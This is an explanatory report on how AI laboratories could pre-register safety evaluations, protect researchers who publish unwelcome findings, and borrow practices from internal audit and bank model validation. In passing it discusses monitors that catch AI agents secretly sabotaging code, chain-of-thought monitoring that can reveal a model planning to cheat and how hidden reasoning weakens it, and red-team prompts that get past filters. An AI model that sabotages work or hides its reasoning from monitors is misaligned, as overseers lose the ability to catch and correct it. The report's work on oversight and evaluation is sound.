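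Teams have to choose this threshold before they see the data so that they can't pick one the result happens to clear. They also need a large enough sample. FORRT, a group that promotes open and reproducible research, recommends that replication studies have a 95% chance of detecting a real effect, because missing it would lead people to claim wrongly that it is absent. Wrongly concluding that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability is at least as serious an error.

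Many medical studies have been too small to rule out a meaningful benefit. *Are potentially clinically meaningful benefits misinterpreted in cardiovascular randomized trials?* examined 92 heart trials with no statistically significant result. The results of 71% of the smaller trials and 28% of the larger ones were still compatible with the treatment cutting risk by a quarter or more.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

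The largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with practical biology shows most of these difficulties. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked through five tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was harmless.

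An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, so they had to work out the method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

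The researchers registered the trial before the participants started. The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. They registered a detailed statistical plan after the trial had begun but before they learned which participants had used AI. The people who assessed the samples also didn't know who had used AI.

The trial found no benefit from AI on its main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

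The registration mattered because other results were more exciting. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A team free to choose its main outcome afterwards could have announced that AI helps beginners grow human cells, while a company could have cited only the registered outcome and claimed that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues report all these results and say which analyses they planned.

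They also changed the plan several times and recorded the changes:

- On the second day, they added an easier standard for measuring small volumes of liquid, because so few people were passing the compulsory first task.
- Before anyone submitted a DNA sample, they cut the required amount from 5 micrograms to 1, to match what the kits could produce.
- After the trial, but before they knew who had used AI, they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. The participants had received too little material to reach it.
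- They replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to very small numbers of successes.

Lowering the threshold for success after a trial is much less suspicious here than it would normally be, because the researchers couldn't have known which group the change would help. Readers can check this in the log, which is the main reason to keep one.

The trial's weakness is that so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and chose a sample size that would give them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the rates they observed, the chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success was about 36%. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the group without AI.

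To get more from the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned. It estimated that AI makes beginners 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, but the null result still doesn't exclude a doubling of beginners' success.

Elicitation was probably weak as well. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and some hardly used it. Four in ten never uploaded an image. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which a beginner may not notice, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. However, participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, so encouraging more use might not have changed much.

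The trial also didn't test experts, specialised biology tools, or obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. It used the best models available in mid-2025, which newer ones have since replaced. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst case. A developer that cites the trial to justify releasing a model in late 2026 would need a reason to think that newer models are no more helpful than the ones tested.

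The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, partly funded the trial. It and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The early registration also means that readers don't have to trust that the funders didn't change the main outcome after the results came in.

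### One research cycle in a laboratory

A laboratory could run its own safety research in much the same way. Suppose a safety research team has built a new monitor to catch AI agents that secretly sabotage code. The current monitor catches about 70% of attempts, and the team thinks a gain of ten percentage points would justify switching.

1. **Question.** The team writes down what it wants to know, which is whether the new monitor catches more sabotage than the current one on attempts that neither has seen before.
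2. **Decision rule.** The team will calculate a 95% interval for the gain. If the top of the interval is below ten points, it will drop the monitor. Otherwise, if the bottom is above zero, it will develop the monitor further. Any other result counts as undecided.
3. **Compute.** With 600 attempts for each monitor, the interval will extend about five points either side of the measured gain. The team books machine time for all 1,200 attempts, and the plan names the only executive who can take it away.
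4. **Registration.** The team gives a dated copy of the plan to someone outside both research and product delivery. That person agrees to circulate the final report inside the company whatever the result is.
5. **Pilot.** The team checks that both monitors catch some obvious sabotage, and corrects any faults in the plan before the main run.
6. **Deviations.** For every later change, the team records the date, the reason and whether anyone had already seen results.
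7. **Report.** On a date fixed in advance, the team reports the planned analysis, followed by anything else it noticed, labelled as exploratory.

If the measured gain is four points, the interval runs from about −1 to 9. The team drops the monitor, and the company has learned something from the test. But suppose the product department borrows three-quarters of the machines for a launch, so the team can make only 150 attempts with each monitor. The same four-point gain now has an interval from about −6 to 14, and the result is inconclusive. Nobody suppressed or altered a finding, but the loan made a useful null result useless, which is a good argument for a reserved budget.

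The person who holds the plan does part of what a journal does when it grants in-principle acceptance. The team's manager could do the rest by agreeing beforehand that a careful study with a null result will count fully in the researchers' annual reviews. Otherwise the researchers still have a personal reason to want the monitor to work.

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues present a protocol for testing AI systems that includes many of these steps. They ask evaluators to register a plan before collecting data and to explain any deviations in the final report. The registration can be private or go only to a trusted outside body. This suits a laboratory because a public plan for testing an AI system on biological weapons might itself be dangerous.

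### Who works this way?

No AI developer appears to have published an account of running such cycles as standing practice, though a company may do so privately. The nearest example is a government body, the AI Security Institute. Carro and colleagues report that the institute said in 2024 that it uses pre-registration, and that this speeds up its evaluations while maintaining their quality. They found few details of how it does so.

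Carro and colleagues found that recent system cards from some of the largest developers contained very little about why the companies had chosen the tests they reported, or whether they had run others. So a reader who sees ten good results can't tell whether the developer ran ten tests or thirty.

A second-hand figure also suggests that pre-registration is uncommon in AI testing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes standard reports on AI tests, and its entry for pre-registration was reportedly filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks. The figure comes from *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding pitch from someone who is building a tool for such registrations and so has an interest in a low number. An empty entry may also mean only that nobody recorded the information. Still, if the practice were common, at least some of the 635 records would probably show it.

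Researchers also face little outside pressure to change. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI conferences and journals don't require pre-registration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that they at least ask authors whether they registered their study and, if not, why, and that reviewers ask how many configurations the authors tried. The second question is especially useful in AI research because a researcher can often change a prompt and repeat an experiment in minutes, while a heart trial takes years. But conferences can't apply these checks to tests that a laboratory never submits to them.

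### Exploratory work

Some researchers object that much of their work is exploratory and can't be planned in advance. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) says that copying pre-registration directly from epidemiology is probably impractical, because people who develop models try things and see what works. It suggests regularly releasing new data or rotating the test data, so that nobody can tune a model to one test. Red-teaming is even more open-ended, because testers look for failures that nobody has thought of yet.

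The objection is right about the search itself. A plan that listed every attack in advance would stop a red team from following a promising lead, and might reduce its work to completing a checklist. Researchers who have tried registration also report more stress and longer projects, according to *Reproducibility*, although on the whole they recommend it. To save time, a team with four weeks before a launch would have to write most of the plan once and reuse it for each model.

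However, a team can leave the search open and still decide in advance how it will check what it finds. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* proposes something similar for researchers who build predictive models. They answer a set of questions before training but don't have to commit to a type of model, since choosing one that early could be needlessly restrictive. Registered reports also allow exploratory analyses if the authors label them as exploratory.

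Checking is important because a search produces flukes. Suppose a red team tries 200 prompts ten times each, and every prompt has a 5% chance of getting past the filter on each try. There is a 90% chance that at least one prompt succeeds three or more times. The team would then report a success rate of at least 30% for a prompt whose true rate is 5%. If the plan requires 100 fresh runs of any promising prompt, the team will probably see about five successes and can report the right rate.

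Some evidence suggests that planning research in advance doesn't make it less original. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers compared registered reports with ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and found no difference in novelty or creativity. The papers came from psychology and neuroscience, and their authors had chosen the format, so the result may not apply to red teams.

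A red team also shouldn't wait for the fresh runs before warning anyone. If a model gives a working recipe for a nerve agent once, the person who can stop the release needs to know that day. The fresh runs will show how often it happens and whether a fix has made it rarer.

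## Can a safety team report a finding its employer does not want?

A red team can usually tell its manager about a fault on the day it finds one, but it often needs permission to tell people outside the company or even in another department. An AI developer can still control a result in several ways after the research is finished.

- Publication approval: reviewers decide whether a paper may appear outside the company, and can ask for changes first.
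- Legal review: lawyers look for trade secrets, breaches of contract and sentences that an opponent could quote in court.
- Confidentiality terms: employment contracts and exit agreements limit what staff may say, sometimes even after they leave.
- Limits on contact: staff may talk to outside researchers only about certain subjects or through certain channels.
- Dismissal: the company can end the employment of someone who, in its view, broke the other rules.

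The hypothetical red team wrote that a simple trick defeats a filter in three attempts out of ten. Its employer has good reason to keep the trick secret until engineers repair the filter. It may also want to hide the filter's design from rivals and remove any details that would help someone make a weapon. Spying is also a concern. In 2026 federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

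The company could act on any of these reasons and still publish the figure of three in ten. But the reviewers who remove the trick can remove the figure too, and outsiders can't tell why a sentence is missing.

### Google and Timnit Gebru

The best-known dispute over publication approval took place at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the risks of large language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* discussed the energy used in training, the prejudices models pick up from their training text, and how easily readers mistake fluent text for understanding. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it.

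Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that reviewers had received the paper a day before its deadline and that they needed two weeks. He also said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had objected to, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't tell her. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her.

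Dean may have been right that the paper left out relevant work. But Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Even a reasonable standard can block inconvenient papers if managers apply it only to them. The conference that accepted the paper had its own reviewers, who could judge whether relevant work was missing. The paper appeared in March 2021, partly because Google had no power over the academics who helped write it.

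Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added a separate review that year for "sensitive topics", including bias in its own products. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting such work. A senior manager told the researchers on one paper to "take great care to strike a positive tone". After the dispute, Google's research managers promised a smoother process and tested a questionnaire to identify a project's risks early. These changes would help with late objections like Dean's but wouldn't give researchers anyone to appeal to.

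In February 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, and accused her of moving confidential documents out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The dispute began over research and turned into one over how information was handled, which also happened at OpenAI in 2026.

### Slower publication at DeepMind

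In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. DeepMind had an obvious commercial reason, since Google researchers had published the design behind modern language models in 2017 and OpenAI had used it to build ChatGPT.

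A six-month delay in publishing seems reasonable for a new training method, since the public loses little by waiting. But it can be far too long for a product fault, because the company may have replaced the model by the time anyone reads about it.

The newspaper's sources also said that DeepMind was reluctant to publish results that made its Gemini models look worse than their rivals. They said it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security faults, and said that it publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the faults. DeepMind doesn't hold back every negative finding, since it published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders that year. But those results reflected badly on a research tool rather than on products that people were using, which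 were the subject of the disputed papers.

### OpenAI's economists

A researcher can also leave because publishing has become difficult, even if the company never refuses a specific paper. Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, left in 2025. According to Capacity, he reportedly wrote in an internal email that the company was hesitant to publish studies that might show AI in a bad light. At least one other team member had also left in recent months, according to WIRED's sources, cited in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

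Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that the company should talk about hard subjects. But he said OpenAI also puts AI into the world, so people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes". A spokesperson denied that OpenAI suppressed research and said the company had expanded its economic work.

Kwon has a point, because a company that finds its product is putting people out of work should probably do more than publish a paper. But it can do both, and governments and workers might also want to respond to the findings. Capacity reports that Cunningham complained of reluctance to publish, which is harder to prove than a ban. OpenAI's reply doesn't show that he is wrong, because a company can grow its research team and still become more selective about which results it releases.

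### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety and alignment. Korbak and Balesni specialised in monitoring a model's chain of thought, the steps it writes out before answering. This monitoring can sometimes reveal that a model is planning to cheat, but it would reveal much less if developers adopted designs that let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

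*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, describes how the dispute developed. In the summer of 2026 Redwood Research's chief scientist at the time, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote a draft proposal asking companies not to use such designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one by August. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and gave him a version without company secrets.

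At the time, Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the investigation, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. To find the source, OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and found that some of the researchers had set their messages to him to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

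Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which they made public on 8 October. OpenAI replied the next day with a statement from its research leaders. Financial Express reproduces the statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

| Disputed point | The researchers | OpenAI |
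|---|---|---|
| Why it dismissed them | They had raised safety concerns and worked closely with outsiders | They had broken clear rules on sensitive information, more than once |
| What they shared | No confidential information with anyone outside the company | They mishandled sensitive information, and not only with an outside evaluator |
| Contact with METR and Greenblatt | It was part of their jobs, within the rules of the time | They went outside established procedures |
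| Signal | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | Nobody had approved Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | She had asked for its removal, opened one message by mistake and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not the problem |
| Further misconduct | OpenAI never explained it to them | There was a significant breach beyond what the letter describes |

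OpenAI might be right about the rule on approved channels and the researchers right that they leaked nothing, because an employee could break such a rule without revealing a secret. The three and Greenblatt all deny giving anything to The Information, and OpenAI doesn't accuse them of it in its statement.

The sharpest conflict is over what the fired researchers did and what OpenAI told them. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him a reason only verbally and without details. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI cited email access as the reason for firing her. A company spokeswoman then said the access wasn't a problem, which leaves it unclear why Wang was fired.

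In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledges that a company with good reasons for a dismissal may have legal, ethical and practical difficulty in making them public. Giving the reasons in a private letter to the dismissed person is much less difficult. A lawyer might still advise against it, because the letter could end up in court. But without a letter, the three researchers can't answer the charge and their former colleagues can't learn from it.

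Even a proven breach wouldn't settle why OpenAI dismissed the researchers, because a manager can enforce a real rule selectively. A more informative test is how OpenAI treated employees who had used Signal in the same way but had never criticised the company. OpenAI's account would look much stronger if it dismissed them too, but the researchers' account would if it only warned them.

The company had faced a similar dispute before. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

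Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing someone, because people who don't know which conversation led to the dismissal will probably avoid all similar ones. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. They also asked it to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, and not to make its models harder to monitor.

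OpenAI said in an internal memo that it "strongly" agreed with these recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In October, Anthropic adopted a fairly clear rule of the kind recommended. Its employees should share information with METR, except in certain categories such as model architectures. An employee can still misjudge whether a detail falls in an excluded category, but knows that talking to METR is allowed.

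Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman about the case on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed others for raising concerns. They set a deadline of 13 November for answers. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) also describes a separate warning that the lawmakers cited from The New York Times. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees told executives that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

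If that account is accurate, nobody stopped the two employees from warning the people who could act, but OpenAI kept to its schedule. OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter from one of the lawmakers didn't mention the warnings, so the lawmakers learned of them from a newspaper.

### What California protects

In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could keep equity they had already earned only if they signed documents that forbade criticism of the company (The Hindu, *How the cracks in OpenAI's foundation reignited mistrust in Sam Altman*). OpenAI then said it would release former staff from those terms. In June more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for better whistleblower protection in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

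In 2025, the California Legislature passed SB 53, which forbids developers of the most powerful models from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate.

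A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial.

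Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. Tech Policy Press notes an exception for any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report.

SB 53's wording leaves large gaps in who is protected. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law doesn't cover outside evaluators or contractors, whom AI companies often use as red-teamers. It is also unclear how many of a laboratory's own employees are covered. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing the group of protected employees. The table applies SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law to invented cases.

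| Who reports what | To whom | Protected? |
|---|---|---|
| A red-team employee finds that a model could help someone kill hundreds with a nerve agent | The attorney general | Yes, with reasonable cause |
| The same employee reports the same finding | METR or a newspaper | Not under SB 53 |
| A contractor on the red team reports it | The attorney general | Probably not, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee |
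| An engineer in the product department believes that a system card misleads readers about catastrophic risk | The attorney general | Yes, as a report of a possible breach of the law |
| A safety researcher expects a fault to kill 40 people | The attorney general | Not as a catastrophic risk |
| An economist says that managers buried a study of job losses | Anyone | Not unless burying it broke a law |

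The fourth case matters most when a company wants to hide a finding. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. If a manager cuts a bad result and the remaining document misleads readers, the law protects any employee who reports this to the state. If the company publishes nothing about a danger outside the law's scope, there may be no violation to report, so SB 53 would have done little for Gebru or Cunningham.

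Korbak and Balesni probably count as covered employees. The law doesn't protect their conversations with METR and Greenblatt, but it might protect their warnings to managers. A court would have to decide whether their concerns about a future model design described a "specific and substantial" danger. If it decided they did, and the researchers showed that the warnings contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Vague references to a breach of trust wouldn't meet that standard.

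The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, as LawAI notes, but a developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in under eleven minutes. A lawsuit is a bigger threat because the company may have to pay damages and the employee's legal fees. A judge asked for an emergency order must also consider whether the company's conduct will frighten other employees into silence. But the employee has to be willing to sue, as a former xAI engineer did in June 2026. Berg (2026), in *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, reports his claim that the company dismissed him after he repeatedly warned about its Grok chatbot.

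A report may also lead to no action. LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger when no law has been broken. But California's November suit against OpenAI relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times, so the state has other powers it can try.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack on Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Protecting contractors, and employees who report to an approved outside evaluator, would close two of the gaps.

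### A rule for reviewing findings

SB 53 doesn't require a company to publish its researchers' papers, but it contains a good model for reviewing them. When a developer publishes the safety documents that the law demands, it may remove only what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. A laboratory could apply similar terms to all its safety research:

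1. **Fixed grounds.** Reviewers may cut a passage only for one of the listed reasons, and only as much as that reason requires. They can remove the trick that defeats the filter but have to leave the three in ten.
2. **Deadline.** Reviewers have ten working days. If they don't answer, the authors may publish, unless the paper contains details that could help an attacker, in which case it goes straight to appeal.
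3. **Appeal.** Someone outside the authors' and reviewers' reporting lines decides, with advice from a security specialist. At OpenAI this could be a member of the board's Safety and Security Committee, since Mia Glaese runs both research and safety.
4. **Record.** For each refusal or cut, the company records the original words, the ground, the date and the name of the person who decided.

Under this rule, Dean could have told Gebru that her paper missed relevant work, but he couldn't have blocked it for that reason. DeepMind could delay a paper that explains a valuable training method, but it would have to release a separate account of any fault that users need to know about. The right of appeal should also cover dismissals for mishandling information. The company would suspend the employee's access to secrets during the appeal, give them the charge in writing, and let them respond to someone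 outside their reporting line.

A board could use the record to check whether reviewers refuse unflattering papers more often. Suppose they refuse two of 40 papers that are good for the company's image and eight of 20 that are bad for it. If a paper's tone made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that lopsided only about once in 700 times. This wouldn't prove suppression, because a paper about a serious fault is more likely to contain dangerous detail. But a committee member could read the eight papers and check whether removing a paragraph would have made them safe to publish.

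The rule has drawbacks. Reviewers will sometimes need more than ten days to judge whether a biological detail is dangerous, and a determined manager could misuse a phrase as broad as "public safety". The record would also be a target for theft, since it would collect the company's most sensitive findings in one place.

It would also not include papers that researchers never submitted because they expected a refusal. A dated research plan, like the one in the monitoring example, would help. If a team registers a study in March and has not submitted a report by the agreed date, whoever holds the plan can ask what happened.

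## How does laboratory practice compare with internal audit and bank model validation?

A company's internal auditors can ask why a promised report never arrived and take the answer to the board. Large banks also employ model validators, who test the formulas used in lending and trading. Nobody designed either job for AI laboratories, but professional bodies and regulators have already written down what auditors and validators need.

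### Where laboratory teams fit in the Three Lines Model

The IIA (2020) published the Three Lines Model as an update of the Three Lines of Defense. It groups people by their role in managing risk. First-line staff deliver the company's products and manage the risks that come with them. Second-line staff give them expert help, monitor them and challenge them. Internal auditors, the third line, tell the board whether this risk management works. The board oversees all three lines, and outside auditors and regulators can add further checks. According to Schuett, most listed companies use the model, though it has critics.

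At an AI laboratory, the people who train and launch a model and the engineers who build its filters are in the first line. A red team belongs in the second line because it challenges their work. Engineers at Magic test what they have built, so they do both first-line and second-line work, which the IIA allows.

Safety review boards are harder to classify because bodies with similar names do different things. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, so it is in the second line. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council decides on releases, which makes it a management committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board, and none of the three is an internal auditor.

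Research teams don't fit the IIA's Three Lines Model well. OpenAI's Superalignment team studied systems that nobody had built, so it had no product to deliver and no developer to challenge. The second line is the closest match, since its staff provide expertise. But a safety researcher whose training method goes into the next AI model has done first-line work, and shouldn't judge whether the method succeeded. The IIA treats the lines as roles instead of departments, so a researcher could move between them within a week.

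The IIA also holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their advice is part of management's decision-making. The hypothetical red team would therefore still be in the second line after moving to an executive who reports to the board. The move may still be worthwhile. Second-line leaders, such as a chief risk officer, can report directly to the board, and at some financial companies the law requires them to. But somebody else would still have to check whether the red team does its job well.

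### What internal auditors can insist on

The current Global Internal Audit Standards took effect on 9 January 2025, according to Grant Thornton's *New Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). They require the head of audit to write a charter that sets out the auditors' purpose, powers, scope and position in the company, and the board approves it. A red team with a charter could show it to a manager who tried to remove one of its tests.

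The board has a say over the head of audit's appointment, removal and pay. Under the Standards, it also approves the audit plan and budget, and works with senior managers to give auditors unrestricted access to records, people and premises. The IIA advises the board to meet the head of audit without management at least once a year, and preferably every quarter.

The head of audit must confirm to the board every year that the auditors are independent, and report any incident that may have compromised their independence. A laboratory could copy this rule with little effort. The head of the red team would report to the board once a year on every time the team received a model late, another department borrowed its machines, or a reviewer cut a sentence from its work.

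A company can still refuse some of these conditions. The head of audit then has to explain, with examples, how the refusal could affect the auditors' work. If the company and the head of audit can't agree, the head of audit documents the reasons and may conclude that the company's internal audit doesn't meet the Standards. The company can still refuse after that, but an outside assessor can read the documented reasons.

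The rule against checking one's own recent work applies to all internal auditors, not only the head of audit. The IIA presumes that auditors lack objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. An engineer who leaves the filter team in March to become an auditor can't provide assurance on the filter until the following March.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an interval of roughly 110 days between major model releases. At that rate, about three models would come out in the twelve months before the engineer could audit the filter, and the engineer's knowledge would be out of date by then. A laboratory with few experts might do better to let the engineer explain the filter to the auditors straight away, but leave the auditors to judge it.

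The IIA also warns against basing auditors' pay mainly on the opinions of the managers they examine, or on the number of faults they find. The second warning is useful for red teams because a bonus for each fault would reward a tester for reporting twenty small ones instead of spending a month on one that could kill people. A nearly flat salary, which Holmström and Milgrom recommend for work that is hard to measure, avoids both problems.

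### Incentives, competence and influence

Banks have a closer equivalent to a red team. In banking, a model is a method that turns data into a numerical estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known as SR 11-7, on how banks should guard against bad models. It made "effective challenge" a guiding principle, meaning criticism by informed, objective people who can get the model changed.

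Effective challenge of a bank's model depends on the critics' incentives, competence and influence. Critics have better incentives if they are separate from the developers and if the bank's pay and culture reward criticism. They need enough technical knowledge to understand the model, and enough authority, seniority or support from senior management to get its problems fixed.

A laboratory's safety team can be strong in two of these and still fail because of the third. OpenAI's testers now work under research, so their weak point is probably incentives. The weak point for Google's testers, who work in a different department from the developers, is probably influence.

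The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested judging the influence of model validation by looking for "a pattern of actual instances" in which a bank changed a model because of it. A laboratory could keep the same kind of record for its red team, though it would need more than one entry to show a pattern. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests would be one entry.

The 2011 guidance also warns that the people who use a model tend to question results that hurt their business and accept results that help it. Product managers at a laboratory have the same temptation with safety tests. Suppose a test for a dangerous ability gives the wrong answer one time in five, whether or not the model has the ability. If managers demand a repeat whenever the test finds the ability, and the finding counts only if the repeat confirms it, false alarms fall from 20% to 4%, but the chance of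 missing a real danger rises from 20% to 36%. The laboratory can prevent this by setting the number of repeats before anyone sees the first result.

### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, SR 26-2. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling as the reasons. It offers no evidence that independent validation had failed.

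| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it is meant for | All, with less work for small ones | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| What effective challenge needs | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, enough independence to stay objective, standing and influence |
| Reasons to use a model before validation is complete | Too little data, or other limitations | Certain circumstances, such as an urgent business need |
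| Review of models in use | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Validators' pay | Banks can tie it to the quality of their reviews | Not mentioned |
| Generative AI and AI agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new guidance is also weaker because supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states. They can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of the law or an unsafe practice.

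The change most relevant to AI laboratories concerns using a model before it is validated. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), validation generally comes before first use, but "an urgent business need" may justify starting sooner. A bank that does so should tell the people affected about the model's limitations, and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. A laboratory that adopted the exception would need to adopt those conditions too. Because a product manager could cite a launch deadline as an urgent need, the laboratory would also need to name someone else to decide what counts as urgent.

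People who want safety teams to work inside research can cite SR 26-2, which says that the quality of validation depends on the "rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". The regulators took a similar position in 2011, when they wrote that independence was "not an end in itself" and that they would judge it by actions and outcomes. They let developers do some of the validation if an independent person reviewed it critically and did additional work. The 2026 text still calls for enough independence to preserve objectivity and warns that developers and validators may have conflicting incentives. Neither version supports letting a developer's manager make the final decision on the developer's model.

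### A bank model from development to re-validation

An invented example shows how validation works over a model's life. A bank's developers want to estimate the chance that a personal loan borrower will default within a year. They write down this purpose, build the model from records of past loans, and test it on loans they had set aside. The model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default.

Validators who had no part in building the model then examine its design, data and documentation, compare it with an alternative model, and change its inputs. When they double the unemployment rate, the forecast hardly moves, because the developers used data only from good years. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should either not use a model with a significant fault or use it only under very tight limits until the fault is fixed. If the fault can't be fixed, the bank should reject the model. This bank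 approves the model only for small loans while the developers add data from a recession.

Once the model is in use, the bank monitors it. Loan officers sometimes overrule its estimates, and the bank records how those loans turn out. If the officers usually do better than the model, the model probably needs revision.

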